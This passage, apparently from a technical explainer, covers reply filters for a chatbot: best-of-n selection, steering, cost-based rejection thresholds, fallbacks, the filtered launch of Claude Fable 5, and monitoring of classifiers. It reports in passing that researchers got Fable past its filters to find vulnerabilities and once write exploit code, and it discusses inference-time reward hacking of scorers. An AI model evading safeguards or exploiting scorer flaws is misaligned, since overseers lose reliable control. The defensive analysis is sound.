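The candidate then has only an 18% chance of fitting. To have a 90% chance, it would need a score of 0.99975, but a filter trained on 500 labels can't reliably make such fine distinctions. The calculation overstates the problem if the filter, which also reads the context, already gives lower scores to replies to hard messages.

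Iyengar also found that the best threshold depends on the number of drafts. On a test of repairing real software, an agent's first attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Rejecting attempts that scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt. The best results came from using no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. The test counts sending nothing as a failure, so a museum with a useful fallback has more reason to filter a single draft.

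Scoring a suspicious candidate again may not help, because judges often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one barely changed the results on those problems, but it raised the share of correct answers by up to 4.8 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

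### How choosing the top score favours the filter's mistakes

Suppose one museum draft in 200 contains a mistake that the filter scores above every fitting reply. A system that sends a random survivor will send that mistake about once in 200 messages. Best-of-n will send it whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or 2% for 4 candidates, 8% for 16, 39% for 100 and 87% for 400. Raising the threshold won't help, since the mistake has the highest score.

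In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The more candidates there are, the more likely the selected reply's score is too high.

Cobbe and colleagues saw the effect in 2021, when they used a verifier with six billion parameters to choose among candidate answers. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of candidates to 400, then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. They normally used 100 candidates, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

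They did better still by letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions when there were 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 when there were 3,200. A museum can't easily use this method, because two good replies to a visitor rarely share a final answer that could be counted as a vote.

The decline can be much steeper. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a three-billion-parameter model answer questions and used a separate reward model, a network trained to score replies, to choose among as many as 512 candidates. They also tested a penalty for unfamiliar replies. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, then subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. A large error means the answer is unlike the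 typical ones, so the score is less trustworthy.

| Percentage correct | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Varied reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, best number of candidates | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Score only, 512 candidates | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score with penalty, 512 candidates | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only, 512 candidates | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On two of the three tests, choosing the most typical answer worked better than also using the reward model's score. The researchers had trained the penalty only on grade-school maths, but it also worked on unfamiliar kinds of question. Choosing the most typical reply could still work poorly for a chatbot, where that reply may be "Please ask at the information desk."

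### How many candidates to compare

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can perform optimally with the right n if the generator is likely enough to produce good replies. They also proved that it selects replies the scorer overrates when n is large, and that under more realistic assumptions it falls short of the best possible guarantee.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable result by measuring how often the chosen reply wins a comparison against another reply, rather than average quality on a numerical scale. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal under mild conditions. A large n can still do harm, so they also proposed a variant that limits how far selection can move from the generator's usual replies. The variant's performance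 provably doesn't decline as n grows.

Both results depend on choosing n well, and the museum can estimate the best n from labelled drafts. Let u be a candidate's position in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let q(u) be the share of candidates at that position that fit. The expected share of fitting replies under best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

The factor n × u^(n−1) shows how often best-of-n picks from each part of the ranking, where u is the fraction of drafts that score lower. With 4 candidates, 19% of the replies sent come from the top 5% of scores. With 64 candidates, 96% do, so the filter's accuracy on those high-scoring drafts matters much more than its overall accuracy. A labelled set of 600 drafts has only 30 in the top 5% on which to measure that accuracy.

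Khalaf and colleagues proved that f(n) changes direction at most once as n grows. If the museum finds that quality rises and then clearly falls, it therefore has no reason to try larger values of n. Quality can also fall and then rise, or fall throughout, in which case a random draft is better than the top-scoring one.

The ranking should compare drafts for the same message, so the museum needs several labelled drafts per message. Pooling drafts from different messages overstates how well a scorer ranks drafts, because the scorer also gets credit for recognising easy messages. On the software repairs, Iyengar found that a random successful attempt scored higher than a random failed one 79% of the time when he pooled the tasks, but 75% of the time within a task.

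A softer rule reduces the dependence on the very highest score. Soft best-of-n chooses candidate i with probability proportional to

e^(λ × scoreᵢ)

Soft selection chooses at random when λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues built a test in which the scorer was right except on its top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant worse replies. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher average quality than always taking the top-scoring reply.

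Results were weaker in robot control, where *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions and found only a modest benefit. No single setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding rule violations.

Hard messages are a problem for ranking as well as for redrawing. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that adding bad candidates while the number of good ones stays the same can only increase the chance of selecting a bad one.

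Whether ranking beats a simple pass-or-fail check depends on the scorer and the task. Iyengar compared the two using a score that combined many judges and reward models. On maths problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for an answer that a judge had accepted. On science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, against 46–49% for an answer that had passed a single judge. The museum should therefore compare its ranker with a random choice among the replies that pass the check before paying for extra candidates. Two to four candidates are a sensible starting point.

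### Steering the reply word by word

Selection can't help if none of the candidates fits. If the generator writes a step-free route only once in 100 drafts, four drafts will include one just 4% of the time. The alternative is to adjust the probability of each token as the generator writes:

P(next token | text so far, reply fits) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(reply fits | text so far, next token)

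The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the software rescales the results so that they add up to one. The last term is slow to compute with an ordinary classifier, which would have to run once for each possible next token, and vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a second, smaller language model as the classifier. They train it on labelled text, with a code at the start of each example that marks it as wanted or unwanted. At every step they run the small model twice, once with each code, and each run gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If the text so far is equally likely under both codes, Bayes' rule gives

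P(fits | token) = P(token | wanted) / [P(token | wanted) + P(token | unwanted)]

Suppose the museum's generator has written "To reach the Roman gallery, take the" for the wheelchair user. These probabilities are invented:

| | "lift" | "stairs" |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's probability | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Small model, wanted code | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Small model, unwanted code | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Probability of fitting | 0.86 | 0.05 |
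| Generator × fitting | 0.086 | 0.029 |

With the generator alone, "stairs" is six times as likely as "lift", but after steering, "lift" is three times as likely as "stairs". In practice, Krause and colleagues raise the fitting probability to a power greater than one to strengthen the steering, and discard some of the least suitable tokens.

"GeDi: Generative Discriminator Guided Sequence Generation" used a model of 345 million parameters to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. Steering raised the generation time from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token. An earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted the generator's internal activations, took 3.116 seconds. On a toxicity scale from 1 to 3, human raters gave the steered text an average of 1.17, compared with 1.45 for the unsteered text, and did not rate its language any worse. The method needs the generator's probabilities for each next token,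 and both models must divide text into the same tokens.

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) builds the classifier into the generator. The network has two output layers that share all the layers below them. One gives the probability of each next token, and the other estimates, for every token at once, whether choosing it would lead to a wanted reply. This avoids running a second model but requires retraining the generator.

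The Director paper compared Director with a reranker, a separate classifier that chose among the generator's most probable candidate replies. One test used toxic messages that tended to draw toxic replies, and another used conversations in which the generator might contradict itself. Separately trained classifiers judged the replies. FUDGE and PACER are earlier steering methods that run a separate classifier on several possible next tokens at each step.

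| | Safe replies | Seconds per reply | Replies without contradictions | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60.7% | 0.228 | 77.0% | 0.195 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.247 | 87.0% | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.988 | 88.0% | 7.347 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.726 | 91.5% | 7.561 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.316 | 92.1% | 0.190 |

On ordinary conversations, Director's replies were about as close to human ones as the unmodified generator's. People also read a sample of 150 replies to the toxic messages and judged 107 of Director's to be safe, compared with 54 of the unmodified generator's.

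Director beat the reranker by 16 points on safety but only 5 on contradictions. The generator alone did worse on safety, so this fits the idea that steering helps most when good candidates are scarce. The reranker may also have had little variety to choose from, because the most probable candidates tend to resemble each other.

These generators were far weaker than current ones, which should produce a good candidate more often. Steering also requires judging unfinished replies, so it has the same weaknesses as a streaming filter. The museum could first try the simpler method of sampling a new reply with an added instruction, such as "The visitor uses a wheelchair. Give a step-free route."

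### How long the visitor waits

The museum can draw candidates one at a time or all at once. If it draws one at a time and stops at the first pass, with at most n drafts, the average number it needs is

(1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ) / Z

Suppose a draft takes two seconds to write and a tenth of a second to score, and the server can write several drafts at once without slowing down. The table compares three ways of allowing up to four drafts, using the same mix of easy and hard messages as before.

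| Method | Usual wait | Average wait, hard message | Longest wait | Drafts per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.1 s | 6.3 s | 8.4 s | 1.05 |
| Four at once | 2.1 s | 2.1 s | 2.1 s | 4 |
| One, then three at once if it fails | 2.1 s | 3.8 s | 4.2 s | 1.08 |

The third method limits the wait to two rounds and adds only about 8% to the computation needed for generation. Stopping early saves less when most messages are hard. On a set of programming problems that generators usually failed, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted answer saved 5–25% of the computation and solved about as many problems.

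Drafts also vary in length, so a system that generates four at once and ranks them has to wait for the longest. If one draft in ten takes five seconds, at least one of the four will take that long for 34% of messages. Sending the first draft to finish and pass the filter would be quicker but would favour short replies, which are often the least informative.

Ranking also requires generating the full set of candidates for every message, including the easy ones. At the museum, generating four candidates to compare would take roughly four times as much computation as generating one, although 98% of single drafts already fit.

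## Setting the threshold and the cost of false rejections

Whether the museum generates one draft or four, it has to choose a fit score below which the system rejects a draft. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to send an unfit reply than to withhold a fitting one.

### Deriving the threshold

Let A be the cost of a false acceptance, R the cost of a false rejection, and s a draft's fit score. If the scores are calibrated, the draft fits with probability s. Sending it has an expected cost of (1 − s) × A, because it does harm only if it is unfit. Rejecting it has an expected cost of s × R, because the visitor loses a good reply only if the draft was fit to send. The museum should therefore reject the draft when

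s × R < (1 − s) × A, which rearranges to s < A / (A + R)

The threshold depends only on how bad an unfit reply is relative to a false rejection, so the museum can measure both in pounds, complaints or minutes. If sending a wheelchair user to a staircase is 20 times as bad as withholding good directions, the threshold is 20/21, or 0.952. It is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.990 if the first is 100 times as bad. Any threshold also implies a ratio, so a museum that picks 0.99 because it sounds safe is, perhaps without noticing, treating one unfit reply as equal to 99 false rejections.

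Staff can estimate the ratio by asking how many visitors they would needlessly send to the information desk to prevent one unfit reply. Their answer will depend on what is wrong with the reply. Suppose an unsafe reply does 200 units of harm, a vague one does 1, and R is 1. Sending a draft with a 1% chance of being unsafe and no other possible fault has an expected harm of 2, so the museum should reject it even though its fit score is 0.99. Sending a draft with a 20% chance of being vague has an expected harm of 0.2, so the museum should send it even though its fit score is 0.80. No single threshold can make both decisions correctly, which is a good reason to have the filter score serious faults separately.

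Correct rejections cost something too. When the filter stops the staircase directions, the wheelchair user still doesn't get a route. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of software that detects an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, derives a rule that includes the costs of correct decisions. If sending a fitting reply costs nothing and correctly rejecting an unfit one costs C, the same rule for a reply filter is

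threshold = (A − C) / (A − C + R)

When A is 20 and both C and R are 1, the correction lowers the threshold only from 0.952 to 0.950. The correction matters more when an unfit reply is only a little worse than the fallback. If A is 2 and C and R are still 1, it lowers the threshold from 0.667 to 0.5.

In the heartbeat study, the best threshold for treating a patient as having the condition also depended heavily on the stakes. It fell from 0.381 to 0.218 as the assumed probability of a stroke rose from 2.5% to 5.5%.

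A threshold derived from costs depends on calibrated scores. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that such a threshold can't guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. For example, if drafts that score 0.97 fit only 85% of the time, they still pass a threshold of 0.952, even though sending one has an expected cost of 3, compared with 0.85 for rejecting it.

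However, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a classifier with one fixed threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold, since elsewhere it matters only which side a case falls on. To check this, the museum could label 200 drafts that scored between 0.94 and 0.96. If the scores are calibrated, about ten should be unfit. If 40 were, the threshold would be too low for the costs the museum had chosen. A museum with a stricter threshold for school groups would have to repeat the check at that threshold.

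### What happens after a rejection

The cost of a false rejection depends on what the visitor gets instead. The table uses invented costs of 1 for a stock reply sent in place of a fitting one and 20 for an unfit reply.

| What follows the rejection | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A redraw, with a stock reply if that fails too | 0.06 | 0.997 |
| A weaker model, for this reply only | 0.3 | 0.985 |
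| A stock reply | 1 | 0.952 |
| A change of subject | 1.5 | 0.930 |
| A weaker model, for this reply and the next six | 2.1 | 0.905 |

A redraw does little harm because the visitor usually just waits another two seconds. If that wait counts as a loss of 0.05, and there is a 1% chance that a second draft also fails and leads to a stock reply, R is 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.06. The museum can therefore be strict with a first draft and more lenient with the last one it allows, after lowering that draft's score to account for the earlier rejection. But the filter's scores are too coarse to separate 0.997 from 0.985, so the museum might redraw whenever it has any doubt about a first draft.

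The wording of a stock reply affects how badly users take a rejection. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people react when a language model declines a potentially harmful request. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine language models they examined rarely did this on their own, and the six reward models they tested scored it too low. A museum that ranked its fallback replies with a general reward model might therefore choose the worse ones.

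A partial answer for the museum might be "The Roman gallery is on the first floor. Staff at the desk can show you the best way up." This is more useful than "I can't help with that", and still safe for the wheelchair user. The experiment concerned risky requests, so it doesn't show that a partial answer would halve the museum's R.

Changing the subject after rejecting a reply does little harm in a chatbot that people use for company. But a visitor who asks an assistant where the toilets are and hears about Roman mosaics has to ask again, and may not realise that the assistant withheld an answer.

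A weaker model at least attempts the question, but it may also have to write the replies that follow. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) describe this problem for Fable, an Anthropic model whose filters divert some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sending the same request to Fable again triggers another block because the offending text is still in the conversation, so they advise developers to stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. If each of its replies costs the museum's visitor 0.3, a false rejection with six replies still to come affects seven replies and costs 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, more than a single stock reply.

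Switching also costs money, because the second model has to process the whole conversation from the start. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 to 2 times its base price for this, but Bricken and colleagues say it charges a tenth of the base price after one of these fallbacks. If the filter stops a reply partway through, Opus can continue from the text the user has already seen.

The last option is a human who reads doubtful drafts before they go out. This costs about the same whether a draft turns out to be fit or not. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that with a fixed review cost, H, and reviewers who make no mistakes, the cheapest policy has two thresholds. For the museum, they are

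H / R and 1 − H / A

The system sends a stock reply if the score is below the first threshold, sends the draft if it is above the second, and asks a human if it is in between. If H is 0.5, staff would read drafts that score from 0.5 to 0.975. Once H reaches A × R / (A + R), which is 0.952 here, review is not worthwhile at any score. The museum also needs enough staff. If 2,000 drafts a day fell between the thresholds and each took 30 seconds to read, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours, and some visitors would wait a long time for directions.

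### When unfit replies are rare

As the generator improves, mistakes make up more of the filter's rejections. The share of rejections that are right is

u × c / [u × c + (1 − u) × f]

where u is the share of drafts that are unfit, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-rejection rate. With c at 90% and f at 1%, as in the invented museum, 65% of rejections are right when 2% of drafts are unfit. If a better generator cut the unfit share to 0.1%, the filter would correctly reject 90 of each day's 100,000 drafts and wrongly reject 999, so only 8% of its rejections would be right.

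Even so, keeping the filter on costs less than turning it off. The table again uses A = 20 and R = 1, and omits the cost of correct rejections.

| Unfit drafts | Daily cost without the filter | Daily cost with it | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40,000 | 4,980 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,199 | 8% |

The filter is worth using as long as more than R / (A + R) of its rejections are right, which is 4.8% here. That would hold as long as at least about one draft in 1,800 was unfit. A museum that judged its filter only by how often staff agreed with its rejections would turn it off too early.

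The threshold should still change, because an average of 8% can include a large group of rejections just below the threshold that are almost all wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that a calibrated classifier lets users adjust the threshold when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the museum calibrated its scores when 2% of drafts were unfit. At the old threshold, the odds that a draft was unfit were 1 to 20. Unfit drafts are now about a twentieth as common, so the odds at that score are about 1 to 400. The museum should lower its threshold on the old scores from 0.952 to about 0.50, where the true odds are again 1 to 20. Like the correction for balanced training data, this adjustment fails if the unfit drafts themselves change, for example if the new generator makes only subtle mistakes.

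### Rates per reply, per session and per user

A false-rejection rate of 1% per reply may sound negligible, but a visitor who receives ten replies has ten chances to lose one. If the errors are independent, the share of ten-reply conversations with at least one false rejection is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

If a filter wrongly rejects 1% of replies and its errors are independent, a visitor who has three ten-reply conversations has a 26% chance of encountering a false rejection. But errors are rarely independent, because a filter that wrongly rejects a reply on one topic tends to reject the next reply on that topic too. If all the false rejections fell in conversations where the filter stopped every reply, only 1% of conversations would be affected, but those visitors would get no useful answers. The same rate per reply can therefore affect from 1% to 10% of ten-reply conversations.

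A rate per session also can't be converted into a rate per reply on its own. If 5% of sessions contain a rejection and rejections are independent, the rate per reply is about 0.5% when sessions have ten replies and about 0.1% when they have 50. If a company reports the share of sessions affected, readers can compare its filter with one measured per reply only if the company also publishes the length of its sessions and how the rejections cluster.

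Another difficulty is that most published figures are flag rates, which count correct rejections as well as false ones. This includes the 0.38-point rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their 2025 filters. Their 2026 system, Constitutional Classifiers++, flagged 0.05% of queries in a month when it ran on real traffic without blocking anything. Some of those queries may have been genuine attempts to get help with weapons. The system therefore wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of queries, but the figure doesn't show how much lower the true rate was.

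The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also exaggerates the effect of the new design. In their later paper's comparison of the designs, Sharma and colleagues listed the older one at 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, lower than the final system's. The researchers had set thresholds for several of these filters by capping refusals at 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Such a cap is easier to apply than the cost rule because nobody has to estimate A. It still implies a ratio of costs, which the team can calculate from the resulting threshold if the scores are calibrated.

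### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with filters it knew were too broad, accepting many false rejections to release it sooner. The filters check both users' requests and the model's replies for misuse, so the case is more useful for understanding the effects of false rejections than for learning how to recognise a reply that fits its conversation.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, which was available only to selected organisations. Fable's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable's outputs. When a filter detected one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that an answer from Opus was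 a far better experience than a refusal.

Developers who built their own products on Fable had to set up the fallback themselves. Bricken and colleagues warn that every request needs the fallback setting, including those from retry buttons and from secondary agents working on part of a task. If a developer left it off a request that was falsely rejected, the user got a refusal instead of the somewhat worse answer the fallback could have given.

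Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It did so because its tests suggested that Fable could help a malicious user develop a biological weapon, and because harmful biology requests can closely resemble useful ones. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, isolated snake venom components that cause blood pressure to crash.

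Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra breadth a "safety margin". The filters block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. The threshold rule gives the same result when A is very large. If one successful misuse were as bad as ten million needless fallbacks, the system should block any request with more than about a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to misuse. No classifier can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so blocking an entire topic may be the only practical way to apply the rule.

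The margin also makes attacks harder, because the requests just past the filter's threshold are probably harmless and an attacker has to get much further to reach the dangerous ones.

### Complaints and distorted benchmarks

Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, told the publication CSO that Fable had diverted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These are defensive tasks, so a filter meant to stop attacks on computer systems also disrupted the work of people protecting them.

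The average was under 5%, but the figure varied widely between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, collected results from independent organisations that had tried to test the model.

| What people asked Fable to do | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions, averaged by Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's set of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
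| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures come from the same model and the same kind of filter, so the flag rate depends on the traffic as much as on the filter. A biologist might have gotten a fallback on almost every question, while a novelist might never have seen one.

Evaluators also had to decide how to score a question that Fable hadn't answered. Vals AI tried two methods on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus's answers to the blocked questions counted, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The gap of nearly 38 percentage points comes from questions that the filters stopped and Opus then answered correctly. The choice of method made little difference to Vals AI's overall index,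 which was 75.14% by one method and 74.92% by the other.

The fallback did reduce performance on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and Opus passed 15.8% of those tasks. Of the tasks diverted to Opus, 17.6% passed. We can't tell from these scores how many of the diverted tasks Fable would have passed, but the seven-point gap on the tasks Fable completed itself suggests that Opus was not a full replacement.

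*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that Anthropic's measures made it impossible to test Fable's capabilities directly. A score without the filters describes a product that the public can't use, and a score with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. The paper suggests that evaluators report how much of a model's capability its users receive. That seems right for any filtered assistant. If the museum tests its generator with the filter off, it will learn how good the drafts are, but not how often visitors see a stock reply instead.

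### A stricter filter in July

The cybersecurity filters became stricter before they became more lenient. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and once to write code showing how to exploit one. When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said the filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

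BridgeMind, a benchmark project, reran its coding tests the day after Fable returned. The blog rentierdigital reports that Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, mainly because nine of the 12 tasks went to Opus, whose answers received no credit. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often ordinary debugging triggered the filter, but the result shows that a small change to a filter can look like a large drop in the model's ability.

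It is less clear how much harm the new filter prevented. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. One of them was Opus 4.8, the fallback model that would now receive the blocked requests. In the rule that includes the costs of correct decisions, C includes any harm done by the fallback's answer. If Opus 4.8 can do everything in the Amazon report, C is nearly as large as A, so the threshold falls almost to zero and there is little reason to block those requests.

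The best argument for blocking borderline cases is that it adds a safety margin, since a technique that gets harmless work past the filter today might get more dangerous work past it later. Anthropic nevertheless described the Amazon technique as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. The extra margin meant that Anthropic's users had their ordinary programming interrupted more often.

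### What the August and September updates changed

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. The team first rewrote the rules for allowed and blocked content, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the filter, and checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and research with both useful and dangerous applications.

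The 85% figure combines the effects of two changes that produced the improvement. The retrained filter was better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, and the new rules allowed questions the company had previously chosen to block. At launch, a blocked question about a blood test was a false rejection to the user, but the filter was following its rules. A museum can reduce its own rejections by improving the filter or by loosening the rules, and it should record which it did, because only the first makes the filter more accurate.

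People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology gained most from the update, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* dates the update to August 6 for the company's own apps and developer platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow.

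Anthropic has described the 85% in two ways. The August announcement applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, which makes it a change in the flag rate. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, so there it is a change in the false-rejection rate for those subjects. The two changes could be close if nearly all biology questions are harmless. Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that the filter missed before and after retraining, so outsiders can't tell whether retraining let more of them through.

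Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits. This reversed the policy on one of the activities that had led to the stricter filter in July.

The updates came after some customers had begun looking for alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. One founder's account can't show how many customers felt this way, but it suggests that false rejections can drive users away, which flag rates don't measure. A user who leaves after several false rejections generates no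 more traffic, so the flag rate may even fall.

### Whether the cost was justified

Anthropic defended the broad filters by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This argument is persuasive for most users. Without the broad filters, they would have had to use Opus for everything during that time, instead of in fewer than 5% of sessions.

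The defence is weaker for biologists and security professionals. Most of their work still went to Opus, so the early release did little for them. They also faced unexpected switches, which could come from text they hadn't written. According to Anthropic, the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original text may then trigger the filter again.

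Some users also pay for requests that filters block by mistake. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters block before any output appears. It doesn't charge for requests that its other filters block at that stage. The company says that the three filters it charges for had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't publish those rates.

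Anthropic has also tried to reduce false rejections for specialists by checking who they are. Scientists and security professionals can apply for access to models with more permissive filters. A request for a virology method is less likely to be malicious if it comes from a vetted laboratory than from an anonymous account, so the same threshold on the probability of harm allows more of the laboratory's requests. When Fable 5.1 came out, the life-sciences programme had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

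## Testing the pipeline and keeping it accurate

The invented museum now has a filter, a threshold and a fallback. Before it lets the filter stop any replies, it should run four tests, each more realistic than the last.

The team first tests the filter on labelled conversations that it kept out of training, using a threshold it has already fixed. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, it needs a fresh test set. The test conversations should also be more recent than the training ones, because the deployed filter will always handle conversations newer than its training data.

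The next test cases are hard negatives of both kinds, which ordinary conversations rarely contain. "The main staircase is no use to you, so take the lift" suits a wheelchair user but contains the suspicious word "staircase". "The lift by the shop goes straight there" looks ideal for her but is unfit if the assistant said earlier that the lift is broken. A filter can do well on ordinary conversations and badly on these cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a language model acting as a judge wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless questions about computer security.

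The third test is a shadow run, in which the filter scores live drafts but the system sends them whatever the score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the flag rate of Constitutional Classifiers++ this way. A shadow run also shows how long scoring takes at busy times and how often a score fails to arrive. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes one cause of missing scores, which is that a judge that reasons before answering can use up its token allowance before it gives a verdict. The museum has to decide in advance what the system does when a score is missing. A shadow run can't show how visitors react to a fallback, so the museum should first switch the filter on for perhaps 5% of conversations.

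The fourth test is to keep labeling random samples of both accepted and rejected replies for as long as the filter is in service.

### Why staff must read accepted replies too

Suppose staff read all 2,780 drafts that the museum's filter rejects in a day and find that 1,800 are unfit. They can then tell that 65% of the rejections were right, but not how many unfit replies passed. The filter catches 90% of unfit replies if 200 passed, but only 25% if 5,400 did. The rejected drafts would look the same in both cases, so reading more of them can't show what share the filter catches.

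Reading accepted replies at random is slow, because only about one in 500 is unfit. The museum can save time by sampling more heavily just above the threshold and then scaling each group back up to its real size:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (replies in group × share of the sample that is unfit)

Suppose 3,000 of the day's 97,220 accepted replies scored just above the threshold, and staff find 15 unfit ones in a sample of 300. That suggests about 150 unfit replies in the group. If staff also read 300 of the other 94,220 and find none, the best estimate for that group is zero, but the 95% upper limit is about 940 unfit replies. Unfit replies with high scores are still hard to find by sampling, so the museum still needs its hard negatives.

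Raters should get the accepted and rejected replies shuffled together, without scores, because knowing the filter's verdict could influence theirs.

### When the generator changes

A filter that passes all four tests can later become inaccurate without any visible fault. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* points out that a classifier produces no error message when its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and labels may take days or weeks to reveal the problem. Average confidence is a poor substitute for labels. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that, in simulations of small changes to a safety classifier's numerical inputs, average confidence was 70–75% when accuracy had fallen to 50–55%, close to guessing.

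Updating the generator is the most predictable cause of lost accuracy. A separate filter keeps working, but it has to judge a different style of reply. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* reports that Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60 to 91 depending on which of ten models wrote the replies. Some of that range may reflect how many harmful replies each model wrote, because F1 tends to fall when harmful replies are rare.

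Probes are more exposed to changes in the generator, since they read its activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, altered the models and retested the same probes. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases when the model's weights were stored at lower precision, but in 43% to 54% of cases after common kinds of fine-tuning. Probes for private information degraded most, and those for refusals least. New probes trained on the altered models recovered most of the loss, so the activations usually still contained the information in a changed form.

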